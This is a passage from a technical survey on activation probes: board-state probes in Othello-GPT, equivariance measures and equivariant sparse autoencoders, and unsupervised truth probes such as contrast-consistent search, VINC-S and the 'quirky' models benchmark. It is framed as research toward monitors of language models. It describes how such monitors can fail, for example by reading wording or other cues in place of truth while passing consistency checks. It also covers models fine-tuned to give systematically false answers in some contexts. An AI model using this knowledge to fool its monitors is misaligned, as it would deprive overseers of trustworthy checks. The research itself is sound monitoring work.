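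Each turn swaps the labels of nearly all discs. Captured discs keep their label because, both before and after the capture, they belong to the opponent of the player about to move. Turn parity (whether the number of moves so far is odd or even) therefore converts between these labels and black/white labels. A developer can determine a disc's colour from the score p(w·h), using one set of weights for both players. Separate black/white probes for odd and even turns would have to learn w and −w, each from half of the data.

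However, when a player has no legal move and must pass, the players' roles no longer match odd and even moves, and the list of moves doesn't mark the pass. Garg (2026) found in *How High Is 0.6?* that Othello-GPT's top prediction was legal in 99.94% of all positions but 98.67% of positions after a pass.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses these directions. To change a disc from "theirs" to "mine", they added the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer. They counted two kinds of error on the altered board: illegal moves the network predicted and legal moves it missed. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the edit to 0.10 with it. When the edit erased a disc instead, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found some attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves and others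 that attend only to the opponent's, which is consistent with the network storing the board relative to the current player.

The board representation does not explain all of the network's behaviour. From about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and the probes became less accurate towards the end of the game. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions in late positions, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has a second, simpler way to find legal moves once few squares are empty. A monitor could also score well on average but do worse in situations where the model does not need the property the monitor reads.

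### How much the relative labels add

High accuracy alone does not establish that a probe reads the board, because much of the board is easy to guess. Garg measured how much by training classifiers on a summary of the moves, without the network. The summary recorded which player had placed a disc on the square and how long ago, but ignored all captures. The probes then had to beat the best of these classifiers:

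| Labels | Baseline without captures | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.745 | 0.892 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.986 | 0.985 |

The linear probe for mine and theirs beat the baseline by about 0.18, closing 92% of the gap to perfect accuracy. The linear probe for black and white did not beat it, so disc placement alone could account for its score. The baseline used decision trees, which are more flexible than a linear probe, but even a linear baseline reached 0.76. The nonlinear probe for black and white did show a real gain, so the colour information is in the activations, but a linear probe cannot read it.

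Garg's probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, so more data might raise their scores. A baseline that roughly estimated captures would also score higher, which would shrink the gain. Neither change is likely to close a gap of about 0.24 between two linear probes on the same network. The whole improvement came from choosing labels to suit the symmetry, without adding transformed training examples or restricting the weights.

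Othello-GPT is also an unusually clean case because a linear probe can recover each square's state from only one pair of directions. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested this by deleting the two directions that a probe uses to tell a square's three labels apart, then training a new probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, the rate for guessing among three labels. By contrast, a probe for harmful requests can reach high accuracy in training by detecting how-to phrasing instead of harmfulness.

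Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested monitoring by feeding the model illegal moves. Some moves landed on occupied squares, some trapped no discs, and some would have been legal only for the other player. The last kind breaks the alternation of turns that the mine/theirs labels depend on. Linear probes separated legal from illegal moves accurately, though they were least accurate on moves onto occupied squares.

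Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labels. It measures the distance between activations at consecutive moves and flags a move if the distances from that move onwards are unusually short compared with those before it. Because it needs the later distances, it flags a move three moves late. Its AUROC was about 0.68, and about 0.75 on features from the best of eight sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into simpler parts).

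### Renaming the moves

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) tested an exact version of translation. They trained a transformer of the same size on 20 million ordinary games and 20 million games written in a code that renames every square. A game and its coded copy have the same board after every move, so the task symmetry is exact even though the two inputs use different names for every square.

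They trained separate mine/theirs/empty probes on the two versions and compared their directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.03, no better than chance. Applying the single best rotation at each layer raised it to 0.98. The baseline for that result is 0.68, because rotations in 512 dimensions are flexible enough to bring even randomly shuffled probes to that level.

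Chawla and colleagues also ran a stronger test on the activations themselves. They used pairs of matching games to fit one rotation M for all layers and all moves. They then fed the network new games in the ordinary notation, applied M at a single layer and compared the predictions with the correct moves in the coded notation. The score was close to 1 at every layer except the last, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uniform guessing. Without the rotation, it was −2.9. The network had learned φ(gx) ≈ Mφ(x) with one M for the whole network.

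A probe trained only on ordinary games should still be nearly useless on coded ones, because the direction it learns is almost unrelated to the right direction for coded games. A probe trained on one half of each orbit can therefore fail on the other half even when the activations follow the symmetry almost perfectly. A developer could repair the probe without new labels by replacing w with Mw, but would need matching pairs of games to estimate M.

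### Probes that share weights across the board

All of these probes treat each square separately. With 64 squares and three labels, they have 192 directions of 512 weights each, or 98,304 weights. But "mine" means the same thing on every square, and Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built this into the probe. Their tensor product probe has three learned parts:

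- a vector r for each of the 64 squares,
- a vector f for each of the three labels,
- a linear map that turns the activation h into a matrix B(h).

The score for label c on square s is

r_sᵀ B(h) f_c

For a given square and label, this is still a linear probe. But all 192 directions are built from the same parts, so a training example about one square also adjusts parts shared with the other squares.

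In the main version, each r has 52 entries and each f has 2, so B(h) has 104 entries and the linear map has 104 × 512 = 53,248 weights. The vectors for squares and labels bring the total to 56,582, about 58% as many as in the separate probes. Both kinds of probe reached 99% accuracy. A version that builds each square's vector from a row and a column needed 65,670 weights and was also nearly perfect.

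To test whether any compression method would work simply because the 192 directions overlap, Lee and colleagues compressed the separate probes with singular value decomposition, a standard method that keeps the most important shared directions. With the same number of weights as the tensor product probe, accuracy was only 85%, and reaching 99% took about 1.5 times as many weights. The comparison somewhat favours the tensor product probe, because training tuned its weights for accuracy, whereas the separate probes were compressed without further training.

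The label vectors also represent turn parity compactly. Their first main direction separates empty from occupied squares, and the second separates the current player's discs from the opponent's. Ideally, switching to the other player's point of view would reverse the second coordinate and leave the first unchanged, and the same small matrix would do this for all 64 squares. However, sharing across squares assumes something looser than a symmetry of the game. Moving a pattern from the centre to a corner changes the game, because neither player can trap a disc in a corner.

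The probe's accuracy is not evidence that Othello-GPT organises the board this way, because the same type of probe also reached 99% when trained on a random code. Lee and colleagues made this code by giving each combination of square and label a random vector and adding up the vectors for each board. The geometry of the learned vectors is better evidence. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between the squares' vectors for Othello-GPT, against 24% for the random code. Edits based on the tensor product probe also changed the predicted moves almost without error, even for several squares at once, although the experiment searched over edit strengths for each test position. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the network itself computes tensor products.

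They also point out that a developer has to know the structure before training the probe. For deception, there is no equivalent of a complete list of squares. A probe with fewer weights might also need fewer labelled examples, but equal accuracy on plentiful data does not show that it does.

### Measuring how activations respond to a change

If activations follow a symmetry, a developer can use M to tie a probe's weights or convert them, so it helps to measure how well the relation holds. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted M to pairs of original and transformed images and used the remaining error to measure how far the network was from equivariance. A more recent measure, the Lie derivative, requires no fitting. It measures how quickly the activation departs from the expected change, relative to its size, under a tiny change to the input, such as a slight rotation. But the developer has to specify the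 expected change in advance, and for a hidden layer it is usually unknown.

A wrong guess can reverse the ranking. Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, compared four networks that process sets of points in a plane. For both measures in this table, 0 would mean perfect equivariance:

| Network | Lie-derivative error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by design | 1.000 | 0.000 |
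| Ordinary, trained on rotated copies | 0.370 | 0.009 |
| Ordinary, trained without them | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Ordinary, untrained | 0.252 | 0.460 |

The Lie-derivative measure ranked the exactly equivariant network last and the untrained one first. The untrained network's features hardly changed from one input to another, so they hardly changed under rotation either.

The alternative in the last column, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar the examples are to one another before and after the change. For linear CKA, one subtracts the mean activation and calculates the dot product of every pair of examples, first for the originals and then for the transformed copies. If M is orthogonal, the two sets of dot products are identical, because

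(Mhᵢ)·(Mhⱼ) = hᵢ·hⱼ

CKA is then exactly 1, and nobody needs to know M. A value below 1 rules out exact equivariance with an orthogonal M.

A low CKA value is harder to interpret, because CKA can fall even when no information is lost. It dropped to 0.04 when Schlesinger and colleagues relabelled the outputs of an equivariant filter, which preserved all the information. A value of 1 does not guarantee a reliable probe either. CKA should be close to 1 for the renamed Othello games, since a rotation connects the two sets of activations, yet the probes for the two versions point in unrelated directions. A monitor without access to M needs invariance along its own direction, which CKA does not measure.

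*SEIS* (2026) gives each layer separate scores for equivariance and invariance. Schlesinger and colleagues found that the equivariance score fails to detect equivariance in networks where a rotation mixes the feature channels as well as moving them around the image.

They also used CKA to test augmentation. Across six image and physics tasks, training ordinary networks on rotated copies usually made their final layer more equivariant. Colouring black-and-white pictures was an exception, perhaps because it relies more on texture than on position. Here too, they used the copies to train the network itself, not a probe.

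### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its encoder calculates how strongly each direction is present, and its decoder adds up the directions weighted by those strengths. If a network's activations change when an image rotates, an ordinary sparse autoencoder may use several dictionary entries for the same feature at different angles.

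Erdogan and Lucic's *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders* separates the feature from the angle:

1. Record the activations for an image and its rotated copies.
2. Train the encoder and decoder to reproduce the activation of the unrotated image, whichever copy they receive. (Two variants instead penalise differences between the copies, either after the encoder or after the decoder.)
3. Separately, fit the matrix M so that applying it p times to the original activation gives the activation after p quarter turns.

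The features no longer depend on the angle, so any probe trained on them is approximately invariant. M can restore the angle when a task needs it.

For a convolutional network trained on pictures of simple shapes, M predicted the rotated activations with an R² of 0.993, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.176 for assuming that rotation changes nothing. A vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs was already nearly invariant, so M only raised R² from 0.950 to 0.981. For a network for blood cells, R² rose from 0.777 to 0.883. The method tends to help more when the activations vary more under rotation.

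The probing tests covered 180 yes-or-no questions about the shapes, four classes of galaxy and 18 types of blood cell. Probes on the equivariant features were generally more accurate than probes on features from the other sparse autoencoders. The other autoencoders were also trained on rotated copies, so building in the symmetry improved accuracy here beyond what augmentation alone achieved. Full augmentation and hard tying are equivalent for a single linear probe, but not for a nonlinear encoder with a limited number of active features.

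Probes on the raw activations, the more relevant comparison for a monitor, were often better than probes on any sparse autoencoder. On galaxies, the equivariant features caught up with the raw activations only as the probe used more features. The equivariant autoencoders were also usually worse at reconstructing activations from the pretrained networks. The best variant is hard to predict, since penalising differences after the encoder gave the weakest equivariant results on galaxies and the strongest on blood cells. The method handles finite groups built from one or two basic transformations, such as quarter turns and flips, but paraphrases can't be generated from a comparably short list.

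### Reading a property and predicting its change

A network can contain the answer to a question without containing enough information to predict how its activations will change when the input changes. For example, a probe can perfectly read the number stored in Bökman and Kahl's hidden unit but cannot predict the effect of a swap. Sun (2026), in *Transformation Laws in Neural Representations*, gives the general condition: a change to the input has a matching operation on activations exactly when any two inputs with the same activation still have the same activation as each other after the change.

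Sun studied this with colour. Hues form a circle, so a change of hue is a rotation by a known angle. Sun recorded the activations of trained vision networks for shapes in many hues and split the variation into waves that repeat once per circle, twice, and so on. The first two waves accounted for 84–88% of the variation, and their directions were nearly the same for different shapes. Changing the hue by an angle Δ then rotates one pair of coordinates by Δ and another by 2Δ.

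Because these rotations are known, Sun fixed them in advance and trained only a small encoder that maps activations to the right coordinates. This is close to tying a probe's weights with an exact R(g). It worked well on simple rendered shapes, where the encoder predicted the hue of shapes absent from its training with a median error of 3.4 degrees.

Most of this structure seems to come from the images and the architecture. In one comparison, an untrained network showed the pattern more strongly than a trained one (0.976 against 0.868). A single linear operation for all starting colours failed in cases where an operation fitted to the local range of hues succeeded.

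Sun also found that a random rotation could score higher on one geometric measure than the correctly fitted operation while destroying the network's later computations. Tests of a proposed M therefore need to include what the network does with the changed activations, as Chawla and colleagues' tests did.

In an unfinished experiment described on an online forum, a probe and such a causal test disagreed. The experiment compared two classifiers of gravitational-lens images, one with an encoder built to be equivariant to quarter turns and flips. At one layer, probes for orientation performed about equally well on both networks, but swapping activations between images affected the ordinary network's output 3.6 times as much. A fixed physics calculation in the middle of both networks may filter out the part of the signal that affects the output while leaving enough for a probe to read. However,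 the ordinary network also had 13 times the reconstruction error, and the probes received differently processed inputs. The experimenter concedes that the difference in quality could explain the whole result.

### From exact symmetries to text

Othello-GPT and the renamed games show that a transformer can learn a symmetry from examples alone, and that linear probes can use it if the labels are right. These experiments also had conditions that text rarely provides. Both players follow the same rules, the training games were random, and a program supplied every label. A user and an assistant also take turns, but they have different roles.

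Training on random games seems to matter a great deal. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board with the same player to move. The legal moves are then identical, which is another exact invariance. Cao and colleagues cite work by Vafa and others on an Othello-GPT trained on championship games. It accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, it mostly produced invalid games. Human players favour certain openings, so a network can predict their moves fairly well without learning that the order is irrelevant, and human writing is at least as uneven as human play.

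Labels are also easier to predict from text than from a list of Othello moves. Garg applied the same kind of baseline to published probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chat model's activations. A classifier that counted short strings of words and letters reached accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98, and the probes reached 0.94 to 0.98. The role-played conversations had been written to reveal these attributes, so a high score did not show that a probe detected anything beyond the wording.

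It is also unknown whether these results hold at larger scale. Chawla and colleagues tested one eight-layer architecture, always with equal numbers of games in the two versions. They caution that real text mixes many sets of rules, most of them implicit. The Othello experiments provide no evidence about whether a single M would still emerge from such a mixture, in which plain statements outnumber negated ones.

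## Truth probes trained on negation and paraphrase consistency

The main attempts to build a text symmetry into a probe's training objective concern truth. Negating a statement flips its truth value and rewording it preserves that value, and people know this even when they don't know whether the statement is true. A probe can therefore learn from these symmetries without labels, which would be useful where human labels are unreliable or the questions are too hard for people to answer.

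### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a linear probe to answer yes-no questions. It works as follows:

1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of them is true and the other is false.
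2. Record the activation at the last token of each statement, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every h⁺ and the average "No" activation from every h⁻. Without this normalisation, the probe could simply detect which word came last.
4. Convert the probe's scores into probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, and choose w and b to minimise the average of (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² over all pairs. Because the result depends on the random starting weights, do this ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss.
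5. Answer a new question "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above ½.

The first part of the loss, the consistency term, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. This happens when the scores of the two statements are exact opposites, which is the sign-flip condition from the earlier calculation. A useless probe that gives every statement a probability of 0.5 also meets this condition, but the second part of the loss, the confidence term, adds 0.25 to its loss. A probe that gives every statement a probability of 0 is also useless and makes the confidence term zero, but the consistency term adds 1 to its loss.

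Models trained on consistency objectives can collapse in practice. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a model for reading medical images that learned to answer "Yes" to every question when it was fine-tuned only to give the same answer to paraphrased questions.

The loss does not determine which end of the probe direction means "true". Reversing the signs of w and b turns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss is 0.01 either way. Burns and colleagues reported whichever orientation gave the higher accuracy on the test set, though they also describe a way to find the sign without labels. Reporting the higher accuracy makes weak probes look better than they are. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) used the same convention in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, where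 randomly chosen weights averaged 63.9% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for CCS.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because its training data included nine of the ten datasets. For the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, against 67.2% for the models' own answers (after an adjustment that balanced the two possible answers). Its accuracy also varied about half as much across prompts. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%, so a more accurate linear probe existed than the one CCS found.

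They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS on the same model stayed accurate, going from 82.1% to 83.8%, but when it used activations from the decoder, the part of UnifiedQA that produces the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

CCS has done less well in later comparisons. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), it reached 67% on mathematics problems, 63% on questions about common misconceptions and 53% on a dataset of instructions and responses, even with the best layer and sign. That paper's own unsupervised method reached 77%, 91% and 68%.

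### The top principal component of pair differences

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method that subtracts h⁻ from h⁺ in each pair and takes the top principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. Its average accuracy was 70.1%, close to that of CCS, although it has no explicit consistency term.

EleutherAI, a research organisation, explains why this method also favours negation consistency. Write a = w·h⁺ and c = w·h⁻ for the scores of the two statements. The variance of their difference is

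Var(a − c) = Var(a) + Var(c) − 2Cov(a, c)

If both scores have variance 1, the total is 4 when they are exact opposites, 2 when they are unrelated and 0 when they are identical. The method therefore favors directions along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores.

But it also favors directions with high variance of any kind. If the two scores along a direction are unrelated and each has variance 3, their total is 6, so that direction ranks above a perfectly consistent truth direction with a total of 4. The method failed on Llama-2-7B, probably for this reason, in Schouten and Bloem's *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025). With activations from the full stop after the answer, the top component classified statements about cities with 51% accuracy and Amazon reviews with 53%, while the second component reached 97% and 92%.

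### How much the consistency term contributes

Fry and colleagues replaced the CCS loss with a direct trade-off. Let D be the average of (w·(h⁺ − h⁻))² and M the average of (w·(h⁺ + h⁻))². With the length of w fixed, their loss is

λM − (1 − λ)D

M is four times the within-orbit penalty derived earlier for a sign-flip symmetry, and setting λ to 0 gives the principal-component method. Across five datasets, accuracy averaged 75.6% with the best λ, 73.1% for the principal-component method and 71.1% for CCS. However, they chose λ using labels, which CCS does not use in training. Since several different losses performed well, they credit CCS's success to the paired statements rather than its exact formula.

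Schouten and Bloem removed one term at a time from the CCS loss, using five datasets on which the full method did well:

| Training objective | Accuracy across the five datasets |
|---|---|
| Both terms | 87–100% |
| Confidence term only | 81–100% |
| Consistency term only | 60–70% |

So the term that expresses the symmetry did poorly by itself. The useless 0.5 solution was only part of the problem, because accuracy was still only 58–74% after they fixed the length of w and excluded directions along which the training data did not vary at all. They attribute this to the many directions with very little variance. Every score along such a direction is close to zero, so the scores of a statement and its negation nearly cancel even if the direction has nothing to do with truth.

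They conclude that a probe should look for consistency relative to the variance along a direction. One of their methods finds the direction that minimizes the variance of a + c minus the separate variances of a and c, which equals 2Cov(a, c). The solution is exact and needs no random starting weights. On a dataset of logical inferences, this method reached 82% accuracy, while CCS ranged from 49% to 90% depending on its starting weights. On a dataset of causes and effects, the method's first direction tracked whether an event was pleasant, and only the second tracked truth, with 70% accuracy.

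### Cluster normalisation

A single irrelevant word can lead these methods to track something other than truth. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), Laurito, Maiya and colleagues repeated an experiment by Farquhar and others in which half of the film-review prompts ended with one random word, such as "banana", and half with another, such as "shed". On Mistral-7B, CCS reached an accuracy of only 0.53 and the principal-component method 0.51, while logistic regression with labels reached 0.94.

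Both statements in a pair end with the same word, but its effect may not cancel out when the method compares them. Laurito and colleagues suggest that models also represent combinations of features, such as "banana" together with "positive". Suppose such a combination contributes 3 to the difference h⁺ − h⁻ in banana pairs and −3 in shed pairs, while truth contributes 1 or −1. The combination averages zero over the dataset, so the usual normalisation doesn't remove it, and its variance is 9, compared with 1 for truth.

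Cluster normalisation deals with this before the probe is trained:

1. Average h⁺ and h⁻ within each pair.
2. Use a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages.
3. Normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each group.

In the example, banana pairs and shed pairs form separate groups, and subtracting each group's average removes the 3 and the −3. Information about truth should remain. Every pair contains one true and one false statement, so their average should carry no information about which is which. Laurito and colleagues say this assumption needs more study.

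With cluster normalisation, accuracy on the random-word prompts rose to 0.77 for CCS and 0.81 for the principal-component method. When the prompts instead contained a fictional expert's opinion of the film review, CCS improved from 0.56 to 0.77, but the principal-component method barely changed (0.68 to 0.69). The normalisation made no real difference to how much accuracy depended on the prompt's instructions.

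A developer who knew about the random words could have written both versions of every prompt and required equal scores, which is an ordinary invariance. Cluster normalisation works without this knowledge, but only if the distraction is strong enough to form clusters. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) used salient features to mislead every unsupervised method in its stress tests, but it tried cluster normalisation on only some of the datasets.

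### The quirky-models benchmark

A truth probe would be most useful when a model's answers are wrong and people cannot check them. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark for this situation. The team fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice but makes a systematic error when it mentions Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's sums have a first digit that is one too high, so the model accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 68.

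In the main test, the probe trains on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and then classifies the hardest quarter in Bob's. "This answer is correct" and "the model will give this answer" are nearly the same property in the training data, but they differ in the test data.

Mallen and colleagues report the share of a performance gap that each probe recovers:

(AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

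The floor, 0.53 on average, is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers. The ceiling, 0.87, is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts. A share of 1 means that the model's false answers do not lower the probe's AUROC.

| Probe | All models, one prompt template | Mistral 7B, one template | Mistral 7B, mixed templates | Mistral 7B, standardised templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
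| Logistic regression on pairs | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Difference in means | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| CCS | 0.54 | 0.67 | −0.01 | 0.52 |
| Principal-component method | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.64 |

The mixed templates present the questions in at least ten different styles. With this variety, the two methods based on negation failed, but difference in means and logistic regression were barely affected. The standardised templates also vary the text but always end with the same question, "Is the statement factually correct?", and both negation methods recovered on them. These methods seem to have been sensitive to wording, the problem that paraphrase invariance should address.

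Since CCS and the principal-component method need no labels, they can also train on questions that nobody can answer. When Mallen and colleagues trained them on all the easy and hard questions from both Alice's and Bob's contexts, the recovered share dropped from 0.54 to 0.15 for CCS and to 0.36 for the principal-component method. But the two methods rarely produced a probe that followed Bob's false answers, so their accuracy on the training distribution predicted their test accuracy well.

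### VINC-S

EleutherAI and collaborators began work on a successor to CCS in spring 2023. They called it VINC-S, for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. The training data consist of clusters, each with several paraphrases of a statement and several paraphrases of its negation. Let m⁺ be the average activation of the statement's paraphrases and m⁻ that of the negation's. The method adds up four matrices:

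- **Variance:** A_var = Cov(m⁺) + Cov(m⁻). This favours directions along which different statements get different scores.
- **Invariance:** A_inv is minus the average covariance among paraphrases, calculated separately for statements and negations. It penalises directions along which paraphrases get different scores.
- **Negative covariance:** A_cov = −Cov(m⁺, m⁻) − Cov(m⁻, m⁺). This favours directions along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores.
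- **Supervision:** A_sup is the covariance of just two points, the average activations of true and false statements. It favours the difference-in-means direction and is the only matrix that needs labels.

With weights α, β, γ and δ, none of them negative, the total is

A = αA_var + βA_inv + γA_cov + δA_sup

and the probe direction is the vector w of length 1 that maximises wᵀAw. Setting the derivative of wᵀAw − e(w·w − 1) to zero gives Aw = ew, so w has to be an eigenvector, a vector that A only rescales. The number e is its eigenvalue. Since w has length 1, wᵀAw equals e, and the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. A standard algorithm finds it without random starting weights. The vectors w and −w do equally well, so EleutherAI used labelled examples to choose the sign.

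VINC-S includes two older methods as special cases. It becomes difference in means when only δ is above zero. It becomes the principal-component method, applied to averages over paraphrases, when α = γ and the other weights are zero.

An invented example shows what the three unsupervised terms can do. Suppose that activations have three unrelated coordinates. Truth reverses under negation, topic stays the same, and wording varies among paraphrases as well as between statements. The terms might then contribute:

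| Coordinate | Variance | Negative covariance | Invariance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Topic | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording | 6 | 0 | −6 | 0 |

The variance term alone selects topic. The variance and negative covariance terms together select wording, which gets 6, compared with 4 for truth. All three terms are needed to select truth.

EleutherAI tested many combinations of weights on the quirky models, with training on Alice's easy questions and testing on Bob's hard ones. The first comparison used the earliest informative layer, the first layer at which a probe's advantage over guessing reaches 95% of its maximum. As long as the variance term was present, all combinations worked well there. To separate the methods, EleutherAI averaged the results over all layers, which with standardised templates gave these AUROCs:

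| Probe | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Difference in means | 0.63 |
| Principal-component method | 0.611 |

The figures are low partly because the average includes early layers, which contain little information about truth, and late layers, where probes often follow the model's false answers.

Every combination that included variance and left out negative covariance reached 0.648. Some of these had no invariance term, so the best result did not require training on paraphrase consistency. EleutherAI concludes that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful". A more favourable reading is that variance and invariance together matched the best combinations with supervision while using labels only to choose the sign.

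The negation term made the probes worse across all layers, though adding the variance term partly offset this. This is surprising because Schouten and Bloem later used essentially the negative-covariance term alone and roughly matched CCS. But they tested their probes on the same kinds of statements they trained on. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give both reverse under negation and stay the same under paraphrase, so neither symmetry can distinguish them. (Schouten and Bloem also cite proofs by Farquhar and others that CCS can find features other than truth.) This inability to separate the two answers could explain why the symmetry terms did not help, but not why the negation term did harm.

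### Limits of the VINC-S experiment

EleutherAI calls all the effects small and the empirical side of the project "largely unsuccessful". The best settings beat difference in means by only 0.018, and EleutherAI identified them by their scores on the transfer test itself, which tends to inflate the top score when many settings are tried.

The paired statements also fit the benchmark poorly. Fine-tuning taught the quirky models to produce an answer at the end of the prompt, but the activations for the pairs come from the answer token, one step later, so they lie outside the fine-tuning distribution. This may have disadvantaged the negation term, although the activations clearly contained usable information, since Mallen and colleagues got their best result by training logistic regression on activations from the same position.

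Another limitation is that every probe in the VINC-S comparison used the symmetries at test time. EleutherAI subtracted the negation's score from the statement's score and averaged the result over paraphrases, and reports that this had a large effect on performance. The experiment therefore measured what the symmetry terms add in training when the final score already uses both symmetries. A monitor that scores each message only once might gain more from training with these terms.

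EleutherAI also cites a 2023 study by Burns and others in which paraphrase invariance did not help when a strong model learned from a weaker model's labels. EleutherAI still thinks the idea is worth trying again on more capable models, whose representations of truth may be more consistent. The largest quirky model had 12 billion parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

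### Invariance losses since VINC-S

As of December 2026, no later activation probe with an explicit paraphrase-invariance loss has been found, though one may exist. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, still uses CCS with its two original loss terms. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) measures whether CCS probes respond consistently when a harmful statement becomes a safe one, but uses this to evaluate the probes, not to train them.

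The closest successors train entire text classifiers. In *Cross Paraphrastic Invariance Learning for Hallucination Detection*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge whether a document supports a claim. They produced paraphrases by translating the text into French, Spanish or Chinese and back. The first stage of training pulled the representations of paraphrases together and pushed apart those of supported and unsupported claims about the same document. The second stage trained the classifier.

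Using about 1% of the available labels, this method reached an average F1 (a score that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 79.1. Simply adding the paraphrases to the training data gave 77.3, and training without paraphrases gave 76.8. The invariance loss may not account for the whole gain, because only the full method also pushed opposite claims apart. A probe also has less potential to benefit, since it cannot move the representations of paraphrases closer together.

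Other results for text classifiers are less encouraging. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) added a consistency penalty to a classifier of users' requests, and accuracy went from 91.56% to 90.92%, a difference within the noise. The penalty may have had little to add because the classifier's ordinary training already pulled examples of the same class together. The method also made its paraphrases crudely, by swapping, deleting or repeating words, which may have changed the meaning of some requests.

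## Why a wrong direction can pass a consistency check

A probe can give perfectly consistent scores and still read the wrong property. Suppose that truth t and a cue c each take the value 1 or −1, and that a probe's score is s = αt + βc. A change to the input multiplies t by χ and c by ρ, where 1 means that the value stays the same and −1 that it reverses. A consistency check compares the new score with χ times the old one, and the difference is

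s(gx) − χs(x) = β(ρ − χ)c(x)

The difference is zero if the probe gives no weight to the cue (β = 0), as it should. It is also zero if the cue responds to the change exactly as truth does (ρ = χ), however large β is. The formula doesn't include α, the weight on truth, so a probe that gives no weight to truth can pass as easily as a perfect one.

The table applies this to a probe that should detect whether a proposed answer is true but relies on some other cue.

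| Cue | Paraphrase | Translation | Negation | Answer-order swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Exposed if the rewording removes it | Exposed | Exposed unless it reverses too | Missed |
| Length | Exposed if the versions differ in length | Exposed if the versions differ in length | Exposed | Missed |
| Language | Missed | Exposed | Exposed | Missed |
| Position of the answer | Missed | Missed | Exposed | Exposed |
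| What most people believe | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

A wrong direction can pass even a negation check, which seems like the strongest check because it exposes any cue that stays the same when truth reverses. A network can combine such a cue with the word that marks the negation, and the combination reverses when the statement is negated.

*Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) measured a similar weakness in a check on written reasoning. The check turns a model's reasoning into a small program, changes a quantity in the question and tests whether the program predicts the model's new answer. Wrong reasoning passes if the model makes the same mistake on both versions. Of the 579 wrong pieces of reasoning that the check could test, 95 (16.4%) passed. More would probably pass for a model with more systematic errors.

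### Arbitrary features and the negation objective

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses negation consistency as its training objective. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that any yes-no feature of the questions can satisfy this objective perfectly.

Let h(q) be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" version of each question the probability p⁺ = h(q) and the "No" version p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The two add up to 1, so the consistency term is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², is also zero. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is h(q).

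For example, let h be 1 for questions about animals:

| Question | Correct answer | p⁺ | p⁻ | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Are spiders insects? | No | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 1 | No |
| Is Rome in Spain? | No | 0 | 1 | No |

The probe has the lowest possible loss and is right half the time.

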